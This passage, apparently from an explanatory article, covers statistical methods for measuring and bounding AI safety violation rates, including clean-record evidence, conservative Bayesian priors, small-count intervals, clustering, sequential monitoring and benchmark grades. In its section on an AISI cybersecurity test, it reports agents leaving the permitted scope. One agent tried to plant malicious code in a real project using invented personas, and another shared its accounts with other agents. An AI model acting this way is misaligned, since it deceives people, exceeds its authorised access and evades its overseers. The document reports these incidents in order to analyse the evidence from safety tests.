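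Somewhere between these cases, the two results are equally strong evidence, changing the odds by the same factor in opposite directions. Kaur calculates that for 520 trials this happens at an unsafe rate of about one in 750. A clean record is stronger evidence than a single violation above that rate and weaker below it. The rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so with 100,000 trials it falls to about one in 144,000.

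These figures depend on Kaur's choice to set the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one. If the acceptable rate were a hundredth of the unsafe one, the crossing point for 520 trials would rise to about 0.45%, because an acceptable system would then be much less likely to produce a violation. The change would strengthen the evidence from a clean record much less than the evidence from a violation. Even if the acceptable system were perfect, 520 clean trials would have a likelihood ratio of 0.59 against an unsafe rate of 0.1%, so no choice of acceptable rate can make a clean record on this test strong evidence against a rate that low.

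### How much evidence is enough?

A reviewer must eventually decide whether to deploy the system. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Deployment has the lower expected cost if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. The odds after the test are the prior odds, O₀, times the likelihood ratio, so the reviewer should deploy only if

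likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × O₀)

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the system is unsafe. The regulator needs a likelihood ratio, unsafe to acceptable, of 0.01 or lower. If the acceptable violation rate is half the unsafe rate, that takes 915 trials without a violation when the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

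A more favourable prior shortens the test. If the regulator initially gives the system a one in five chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4, the threshold rises to 0.04. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the regulator then needs 6,433 clean trials rather than 9,204. Two regulators with different priors can therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same clean record.

Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the most that a tester can run. With that many, a clean record can't halve the odds that a system is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. The maximum is an assumption, and automated testing may already have passed it, since Anthropic searched 141,006 runs for its incident report. But raising it would lower the threshold only in proportion, to about one in 720,000 with a million trials.

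A short test can provide more evidence than a long one if it better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose an expert runs a campaign of attacks on a model, adapting each attempt to the last, and that such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide the same evidence if unsafe models had a violation rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%. The campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sent hundreds of messages, because each message depended on the ones before it.

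The expert must also be less likely to succeed against acceptable models than against unsafe ones. If the success rates were 90% against unsafe models and 85% against acceptable ones, five failed campaigns in a row would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first expert. These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. A developer can estimate the first rate by running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur found that developers almost never publish the result.

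Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur assumes most of the violation rates rather than measuring them. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and readers can reproduce the figures above with a calculator. Kaur's most important assumption is that a reviewer can name an unsafe rate and an acceptable one.

### Why "did not" never proves "cannot"

Some safety claims are about ability rather than frequency. "This model cannot break into a real company's systems" covers every possible trial, so one genuine counterexample refutes it. Testers should reproduce the violation first, in case an error in the grading or the test environment caused it. If testing a model that lacks the ability would produce a reproducible false alarm only 1% of the time, then a reproduced violation is up to 100 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it lacks it.

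A clean record can't prove that a model is unable to break in, because some rates are too low for a record of any length to rule out. A model that breaks in once in a million trials would complete 520 clean trials 99.95% of the time, while a model that is unable to break in would always do so. The likelihood ratio is 0.9995, so 520 clean trials are almost no evidence of which model we have. Three million clean trials would make a rate of one in a million implausible, but a model with a rate of one in a billion would still pass 99.7% of the time.

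Anthropic's six break-ins show how easily a test can miss a real ability. At the observed rate of one in 23,500 runs, a test of 520 independent runs would have no break-ins about 98% of the time. It would take about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A single violation disproves the claim that a system cannot fail, but it may still be weak evidence of how often the system will fail. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook considers an observer who first sees an event on trial N. Using a standard prior, Cook gets a 95% credible interval for the event's probability of about 0.1/N to 4.7/N. The upper end is only about 1.5 times the 3/N upper bound that the observer would have quoted after N trials without the event. The main change is that the lower end is no longer zero.

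Kaur warns against confusing whether a system can commit a violation with how often it does. The likelihood ratio for a reproduced violation compares "can" with "cannot", while the ratio for a clean record compares one rate with another, so comparing the two ratios can't show that violations are many times stronger evidence. If a single violation would be catastrophic, whether the system can commit it matters most. The rate is more useful for a minor violation that every chatbot sometimes commits, because "cannot" was never plausible.

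### Targets that testing alone cannot reach

Reliability engineers faced these limits long before AI developers did, because some of their targets are extremely strict. The best-known target, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is less excessive than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

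By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours on average would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 342 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system in which engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had lasted 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had lasted 70 times that long. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000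 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. To be confident that it hasn't, engineers must again run the system for a long time without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no known method could validate such extreme targets for complex software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

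Less extreme targets can also be impractical to verify. In a study for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

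A car with half the human fatality rate would probably fail this test, since it would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a fatality. A car ten times safer than human drivers would have a 74% chance. A test that allows some fatalities must be longer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, over which we would expect about 43 fatalities.

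How much testing can show depends on the claim, the confidence required and the amount of testing someone can pay for. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) rejects the view, which some readers took from the 1993 argument, that testing is useless beyond a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers have moved the limit by making very long simulated tests affordable. But as tests get longer, doubts about the simulator and the program that checks its results matter more. If there is a 1% chance that the checker would miss every violation, no number of trials without a recorded violation can bring the likelihood ratio below about 0.01.

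Littlewood and Strigini also report that some supporters of regulators have drawn the opposite lesson from their work, arguing that because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing, it is reasonable to certify aircraft software without demonstrating it. The two authors would rather admit that confidence is limited. Society could then refuse to deploy the system, or accept a weaker requirement at first, and everyone would know what risk they were taking.

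### Letting earlier evidence carry part of the claim

The arguments about extreme targets concern testing alone, but engineers usually have other evidence about a system. They may have proved parts of the design correct, or used components with a long history of use. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with a clean record, but it requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible violation rate, and few engineers could justify one in that much detail.

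The choice of prior matters most when the record is clean. With many violations, the data outweigh the prior, so analysts who start with different priors reach similar estimates. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that any convenient choice of prior is questionable when there are no violations. They add that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete. The version in service will therefore nearly always have a clean record, so a method that overestimates safety from clean records will do so for nearly every robot.

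Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from assessors, who state only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors will agree with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to establish the method, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the self-driving cars that Kalra and Paddock considered.

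Suppose the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, with a fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Before any road test, an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. The confidence might come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor has no view about how the remaining 10% of the probability is distributed over higher fatality rates. The assessor wants to test the claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, with a rate of at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

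The next step is to find the worst prior that fits these beliefs. The 90% could be spread over any rates up to the goal, and the worst case puts it all at the goal, because that makes a clean record least likely for a good car. The worst case puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be for a car that is worse than a human.

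This leaves two possible rates, so the calculation is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. Before the test, the odds in favour of the claim are 9 to 1. For 95% confidence, they must reach 19 to 1, so the clean record has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. After n miles without a fatality, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(n × d), where d is the difference between the two rates, 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. Solving for n gives

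n = ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. The reduction comes entirely from the prior, since the 69 million miles only about double the odds. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence would need no test miles, while one who starts with 10% would need 476 million, well over Kalra and Paddock's figure. The two methods require about the same distance when the assessor starts at about 50%.

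The assessor's limited beliefs don't favour rates below the goal over the goal itself, so no amount of driving without a fatality can show that the car is better than its goal. A single fatality also greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. To support the stricter claim that the rate is at most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, with 90% prior confidence, the car needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies, but 3.88 billion if one person does.

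The jump is so large because the worst prior depends on the data. After a fatality, it is one in which a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with a fatality rate at the lowest value the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this value at 10⁻¹⁵. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so under this prior the fatality is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. An assessor who could justify a higher minimum rate would need fewer miles.

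### The chance that the next trials are also clean

A user may care less about a system's violation rate than about whether it will complete its next tasks without a violation. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the next m trials are clean after k clean ones is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). This is about one half when m equals k, so by this calculation a system that has completed 1,000 clean sessions has only about an even chance of completing another 1,000 without a violation.

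Prior evidence can improve on that considerably. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a piece of software has no faults that could cause a failure, and has no view about its failure rate if it does have such faults. After k clean trials, even the least favourable prior gives a 97% chance that the next k will be clean. A failure rate high enough to threaten the next k trials would probably have caused a failure in the first k.

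Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution to this kind of problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and assigns a probability to each, and their theorem identifies the worst prior consistent with those probabilities. It applies to records with failures as well as records without them. Earlier work had mostly solved special cases one at a time.

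Salako and Muhammad show how much a seemingly harmless prior can contribute to confidence in software. Suppose we want a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If every failure rate is equally plausible, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then keep only three probabilities from that prior: that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and higher than that. Under the worst prior that fits those probabilities, we need 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many.

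In that worst case, nearly all the probability is on a single failure rate of about 2.4 in 10,000. Software with that rate could easily handle several thousand demands without failing and still have a roughly 1% chance of failing in the next 46. The uniform prior spreads its probability over every rate up to 100%, and a few thousand demands without a failure rule out nearly all of them. An assessor who chose this prior because it seemed neutral would have assumed, without evidence, that rates near 2.4 in 10,000 were very unlikely.

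When software fails during such a test, engineers may fix the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With one failure on the record, the test requires 9,229 demands in total under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst-case prior.

Sometimes no number of later successes can make up for a failure. In the same example, suppose the assessor's highest range begins at three in 10,000 rather than one in 10,000. After one failure, even an unlimited run of demands handled without another failure wouldn't give a 99% chance of handling the next 46. Under the worst prior, all of the assessor's confidence in the lowest range is confidence that the software is perfect, and the failure rules that out. The remaining beliefs support, at best,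 a failure rate of three in 10,000, which is too high for a 99% chance.

### Does a new version inherit the old one's record?

Developers update AI systems often, and each new version begins with no record of its own. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old version's record can count toward the new one. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

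The last figure is more than twice what the original car needed, although the new version is probably safer. The assessor had 90% prior confidence that the original car met a very strict goal. The assessor's only belief about the new version is how it compares with the original, and a 20% chance that it is worse still allows for considerable danger.

A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. If it becomes extraordinarily long, the new version needs more testing, because the worst-case explanation is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is among the 20% of changes that make things worse. Developers need a way to justify 99% confidence, rather than 80%, that an update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues mention simulated tests before release and collections of past problems that every new version must handle.

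### When the prior is wrong

Conservative Bayesian inference protects an assessor from assumptions they never meant to make, but not from a mistaken belief they stated. Suppose the assessor was 90% confident that the car met its goal, but the evidence justified only 50%. After 69 million clean miles, the method would give 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver, when the correct figure would be 68%. If the evidence had justified only 10%, the correct figure would be 19%.

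A car with twice the human fatality rate has a 22% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, but only about a 0.25% chance of driving Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without one. A regulator who accepts the shorter test makes this car almost 90 times as likely to pass, and relies on the prior assumption that such dangerous cars are unlikely to be tested.

A method described as "conservative" can also give results that are too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one question may be a mild one for another. If an assessor finds the prior that gives the worst average fatality rate and then uses it to calculate confidence in an upper bound, that confidence will be too high. Salako and Muhammad likewise describe the method as conservative in a relative rather than an absolute sense. How conservative it is depends on the claim, the data, the stated beliefs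 and the statistical model. In both papers, the model assumes that trials are independent.

How much prior evidence can support a safety claim therefore depends on how well someone can justify that evidence. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers support claims of around one failure in a billion demands with a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They would instead place confidence in simpler guards that check what the AI does and that engineers can analyse in full.

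A guard that blocks every connection outside a list of approved addresses might well warrant 90% prior confidence. The model behind it probably doesn't warrant that much, and if its developers can't justify even 50%, the method requires a longer record without violations than the rule of three does. However, Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard for a self-driving car may itself need machine learning to recognise other vehicles, and the assessor would then need a separate reason to trust that part.

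## How should a violation rate be reported with its uncertainty?

Most records from heavily used systems contain a few violations rather than none. Kaur describes one example, which Anthropic reported in 2023. The company tested its chatbot Claude 2 on 328 held-out prompts, and on four of them its response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal.

The observed rate is 1.2%. With so few violations, the choice of method for calculating an interval makes a visible difference.

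### Intervals for a small count

The normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from 0.03% to 2.41% for 4 of 328. Both ends are too low. A system with a rate of 0.03% would produce four or more violations in fewer than one in 200,000 such tests, so the data practically rule out the lower end. At the upper end, a system with a rate of 2.41% would produce four or fewer in about 10% of tests, so somewhat higher rates are also plausible.

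The approximation fails because the distribution of a small count is lopsided, while the interval is symmetric. For rare violations, the interval for the expected count is roughly k ± 1.96√k, where k is the number observed. Its lower end falls below zero when k is three or less, and it has no width when k is zero. If a system violates a constraint in 1% of sessions, about 13% of 200-session tests will find no violations and give an interval from zero to zero, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 86.5% of the time. A common rule of thumb is to use the approximation only when there are at least ten violations, and even then it is rough.

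Three other methods work better for small counts. The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated at p itself. With z = 1.96 and n trials, its two ends are

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the rate at which four or more violations would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would have that probability. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee usually makes it wider than necessary.

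The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian credible interval. Its prior has about as much influence as half a violation and half a clean trial. After the test, the analyst's beliefs about the violation rate follow a beta distribution (a distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Method | 95% interval for 4 of 328 |
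|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.03% to 2.41% |
| Wilson | 0.48% to 3.09% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.33% to 3.09% |
| Jeffreys | 0.41% to 2.87% |

Statisticians disagree about which interval is best. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, discuss an earlier comparison of about twenty methods, none of which was best by every criterion. They prefer a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior because it has an average coverage of exactly 95% and the shortest average length. However, those averages give equal weight to every true rate from 0 to 100%. A tester of rare violations cares about the bottom few percent of that range, where a method's coverage may differ from its average. Clopper-Pearson is a sensible default when understating the rate would be harmful, while Wilson and Jeffreys suit a tester who wants coverage close to 95% and a narrower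 interval than Clopper-Pearson gives.

Reports should also state whether an interval is one-sided or two-sided. Breitung and Maes point out that a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for a record without violations allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end. For 520 clean trials, the upper end is 0.71%, compared with 0.57% for the one-sided bound.

For violations per hour or mile, the same reasoning applies to the Poisson distribution. If k violations are observed, the lower end of the exact interval for the expected count is the average that would produce k or more violations with a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the average that would produce k or fewer with the same probability. Statistical software usually calculates the lower end as half the 2.5th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper end as half the 97.5th percentile with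 2k + 2. For four violations, the interval is 1.09 to 10.24. A fleet with four crashes in 2 million miles therefore has an observed rate of 2 per million miles, with an interval from 0.54 to 5.1.

### Precision comes from violations, not trials

The standard error of a small violation count is about √k, so as a share of the count it is 1/√k. Four violations give a relative standard error of 50%, and 100 violations give 10%. The table shows the exact Poisson interval as a multiple of the observed rate:

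| Violations seen | Relative standard error | 95% interval, as a multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.27 to 2.6 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.65 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.2 |

The relative precision of a measured violation rate depends almost entirely on the number of violations observed. A hundred violations in 10,000 trials and a hundred in 10 million give the same relative precision. To estimate a rate of 1% with a standard error of 10% of that rate, a tester needs about 10,000 trials. Estimating a rate of 0.01% equally well takes about a million. A reported rate of "0.0123%" based on six violations has at least two digits too many.

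### When trials are not independent

All of these intervals assume independent trials. Anthropic scored five responses to each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but its count of four refers to prompts. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 4 to 20, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. Kaur notes that nobody can recover the true figure from the model card. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, so responses to the same prompt were far from independent.

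To see what this does to an interval, suppose that trials come in clusters of m, such as five responses to one prompt. Let ρ be the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. The variance of the number of violations in a cluster is

m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent trials, ρ is zero and the bracket equals 1. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect because clustering multiplies the variance by this factor. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information.

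Suppose that 10 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, and that the four prompts accounted for one, two, three and four of them. Both responses are harmful in 10 (0.30%) of the 3,280 pairs of responses to the same prompt. If responses were independent, we would expect only 0.004%. Subtracting the expected share from the actual share and dividing by p(1 − p) gives a ρ of about 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 1,640 responses carry about as much information as 550 independent ones. The standard error of the rate per response rises from 0.19 to 0.33 percentage points.

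Large clusters make a violation rate much less certain even when the correlation within them is weak. Developers often write benchmark prompts by paraphrasing a few templates, and Kaur calculates that clusters of 25 paraphrases with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. Such a benchmark provides about 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would.

The effective sample size is an approximation, because it matches the variance but not the rest of the distribution. Kaur therefore advises against putting it into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The beta-binomial model represents the clustering directly by giving each cluster its own violation probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1).

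The two approaches can give quite different answers. Suppose a tester samples five responses to each of 100 prompts, with an average violation rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.5. If the responses were independent, the chance of 500 clean responses would be 0.7%. The approximation, which uses an effective sample size of 167, puts the chance at 19%, while the beta-binomial model gives 10%. Clustering makes a clean result much more likely, but the approximation overstates the increase.

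### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered a harder case of dependence in July 2026, when it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

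The rate per run is 10/122, or 8.2%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. A Poisson interval based on the 19 actions, from 9 to 24 per 100 runs around a rate of 16, is too narrow because it treats the actions as separate events. AISI says the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Once an agent has decided to push malicious code into a project, creating a false identity and then using it are steps in the same plan, so they should not each count as new evidence.

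Counting runs removes the dependence within a run, but runs can still depend on each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents used them. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted scope. A shared mistake like this can produce several violations at once. If the runs behaved like clusters of 10 with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the standard error would rise from 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points, though the real ρ could be higher or lower.

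The overall rate also depends on the mix of models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions as nine:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Rate | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
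| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The 8.2% figure describes neither model well, and AISI could have raised or lowered it by running Mythos 5 more or less often. If every run were independent and all the models had the same rate, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten violating runs in about one of every 3,000 tests. This is strong evidence of a real difference, although the shared accounts make it weaker than the calculation suggests.

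The rate also calls for caution because this evaluation drew attention for containing a violation. AISI examined the runs closely after a security alert on 28 July and is now checking its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. If most of those are clean, the rate across all of its testing will be lower than 8.2%, and no interval calculated from the 122 runs alone can account for that.

### Comparing two versions

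Developers usually want to know whether a new version is better than the old one, which takes more data than measuring either alone. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of independent trials for each version is about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α depends on how often the tester will tolerate a false alarm, and z_β depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a real improvement. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the two values are 1.645 and 0.842. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% then takes 3,679 trials per version. A two-sided test, which could also detect a rise, requires 4,670. If both rates are ten times lower, the one-sided test requires about 37,000.

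Few public benchmarks are that large. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect this halving of the violation rate only 22.6% of the time. A developer who finds no significant difference on AdvBench has therefore learned little about whether the new version is safer. Clustering multiplies the required number of trials by the design effect. With Kaur's figure of 3.4, a test that would otherwise need 3,679 prompts would need about 12,500.

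A report that claims a new version has improved on an old one should give the interval for the difference between their violation rates. Readers often check whether the two versions' separate intervals overlap, but this test is too strict. Suppose the old version has 40 violations in 4,000 trials and the new one has 22 in 4,000. The Clopper-Pearson intervals, 0.72% to 1.36% and 0.35% to 0.83%, overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 0.83 percentage points and excludes zero.

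Giving both versions the same prompts can make the test more sensitive. Suppose the old version fails on 12 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails on 6, with both failing on 4 of the same prompts. Those 4 prompts don't help show which version is better. Of the 10 prompts on which only one version fails, the new version does better on 8, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 11% of the time. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would raise that figure to about 24%.

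Replays from a single starting point give limited evidence about how a model behaves in general. After the AISI incident, Anthropic replayed part of a transcript to see what different models would do next. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The comparison is fair because every model faced the same situation, but for a claim about general behavior, all the replays form one cluster. As the number of replays grows, the effective sample size of a single cluster approaches 1/ρ, so with a ρ of 0.1, even a million replays would be equivalent to only about 10 independent trials. Anthropic also took the starting point from a run in which Mythos 5 had gone on to attack, which probably makes the 83% higher than it would be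 from other starting points.

### Checking a running count

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the analyst calculates it once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. Developers who monitor a system often recalculate the interval every day, which raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate. That chance is about 14% with five equally spaced calculations and about 19% with ten. If the calculations continue indefinitely, it approaches 100%.

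Choosing when to stop sampling makes this worse. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled a model's responses to one prompt and plotted the Clopper-Pearson interval as the samples accumulated. At a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the responses are), they saw no harmful responses. At 1.0 they saw four, and the interval jumped. Between violations, the upper end of such an interval drifts down. A developer who can stop at any time can therefore report the interval just before the next jump, which can make the system look safer than it is.

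A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate. The developer can then check the results at any time and stop testing for any reason.

One simple version works by betting against each possible rate. For a candidate rate p, the analyst divides the average probability of the data across all rates from 0 to 100% by the probability of the data at p. The average probability of k violations in n trials is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is, so the ratio is

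[1/(n + 1)] / P(k violations in n trials at rate p)

The ratio is 1 before any trials. If p is the true rate, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which on average neither grows nor shrinks. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. The analyst therefore rejects p once the ratio reaches 20, and the interval at any moment contains the rates not yet rejected.

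This freedom makes the interval wider. For 20 violations in 1,000 sessions, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, while the rates with a ratio below 20 run from 0.7% to 4.2%. Giving more weight to low rates in the average would narrow the interval when violations are rare, but the analyst has to choose the weights before seeing any data. A team that needs only a few looks can instead schedule them in advance and split the 5% among them. With five looks at 1% each, ordinary 99% intervals are enough.

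### Testing many categories at once

A similar problem arises when a developer tests many kinds of harm. Suppose a chatbot's true rate is within the limit in all 12 categories of a benchmark, and each category has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of categories. Each category then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. The correction also lowers statistical power, which makes real problems easier to miss.

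The highest rate among many categories is also likely to be an overestimate. If each of 12 categories has 300 prompts and a true rate of 1%, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will show a rate of 2% or more. Reporting that category as the chatbot's worst would then mostly reflect luck. Retesting it on new prompts would give a less biased estimate.

Whether a developer needs to correct for testing 12 categories depends on its claim. If it claims that particular categories have problems, it needs the correction, because any of the 12 could be a false alarm. If it claims only that all 12 categories are below their limits, it needs no correction as long as each category's own 95% upper bound is below its limit. It would make this claim wrongly only if every unsafe category passed its own test, which has at most a 5% chance. But a good system has 12 chances to fail by bad luck, so the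 developer should make each category's test large enough to make this unlikely.

### Turning rates into grades

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, turns violation rates into grades. It sends a chatbot prompts from 12 categories of hazard, and automated evaluators decide which responses violate its standard. The scheme introduced with version 1.0, in December 2024, has five grades:

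| Grade | Share of responses that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons built the reference from small models with openly available weights. Comparing each system with a reference helps when the prompts are unusually hard, because they raise both rates and the ratio changes less than either rate does. But readers can't tell from a relative grade how often the system violates the standard. If the reference rate were 2%, a "Very Good" chatbot could still give nearly one harmful response per 100 hazardous prompts. And if a later version of the benchmark used a safer reference, the same chatbot could drop to "Good" without any change in its behaviour. Reports should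 therefore give the benchmark's version number with the grade.

The grade cut-offs are reasonably far apart compared with the uncertainty in a large test, but not compared with the uncertainty in a single category. Suppose the reference has a 2% violation rate and a chatbot has 1%, which puts the chatbot on the line between "Good" and "Very Good". With 12,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.40 to 0.62. With 1,000 prompts in one category, it runs from 0.23 to 1.07, so the chatbot's violation rate could be less than a quarter of the reference's or slightly higher than it. Both calculations assume independent prompts, which makes the intervals too narrow.

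The 0.1% cut-off is even harder to judge with 1,000 prompts, because a system must have no violations at all to be below it. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.05% would miss "Excellent" in 39% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 0.2% would achieve it in 13.5%. The cut-offs also don't account for severity. A rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for defamation but far too high for help with weapons that could kill thousands of people. The grades are useful for ranking chatbots roughly, but a buyer choosing between two systems on either side of a cut-off should ask for the violation counts.

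### A completed report

Developers rarely publish enough information to calculate any of these intervals. In nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both violations and trials. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on each other. Kaur's proposed reporting template would fill these gaps, mostly with information that developers already have.

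Kaur designed the template for tests that found no violations. To record violations, the example below adds fields for severity and the detector, and gives two-sided intervals. It describes an invented test of a coding agent that had to stay inside its project folder.

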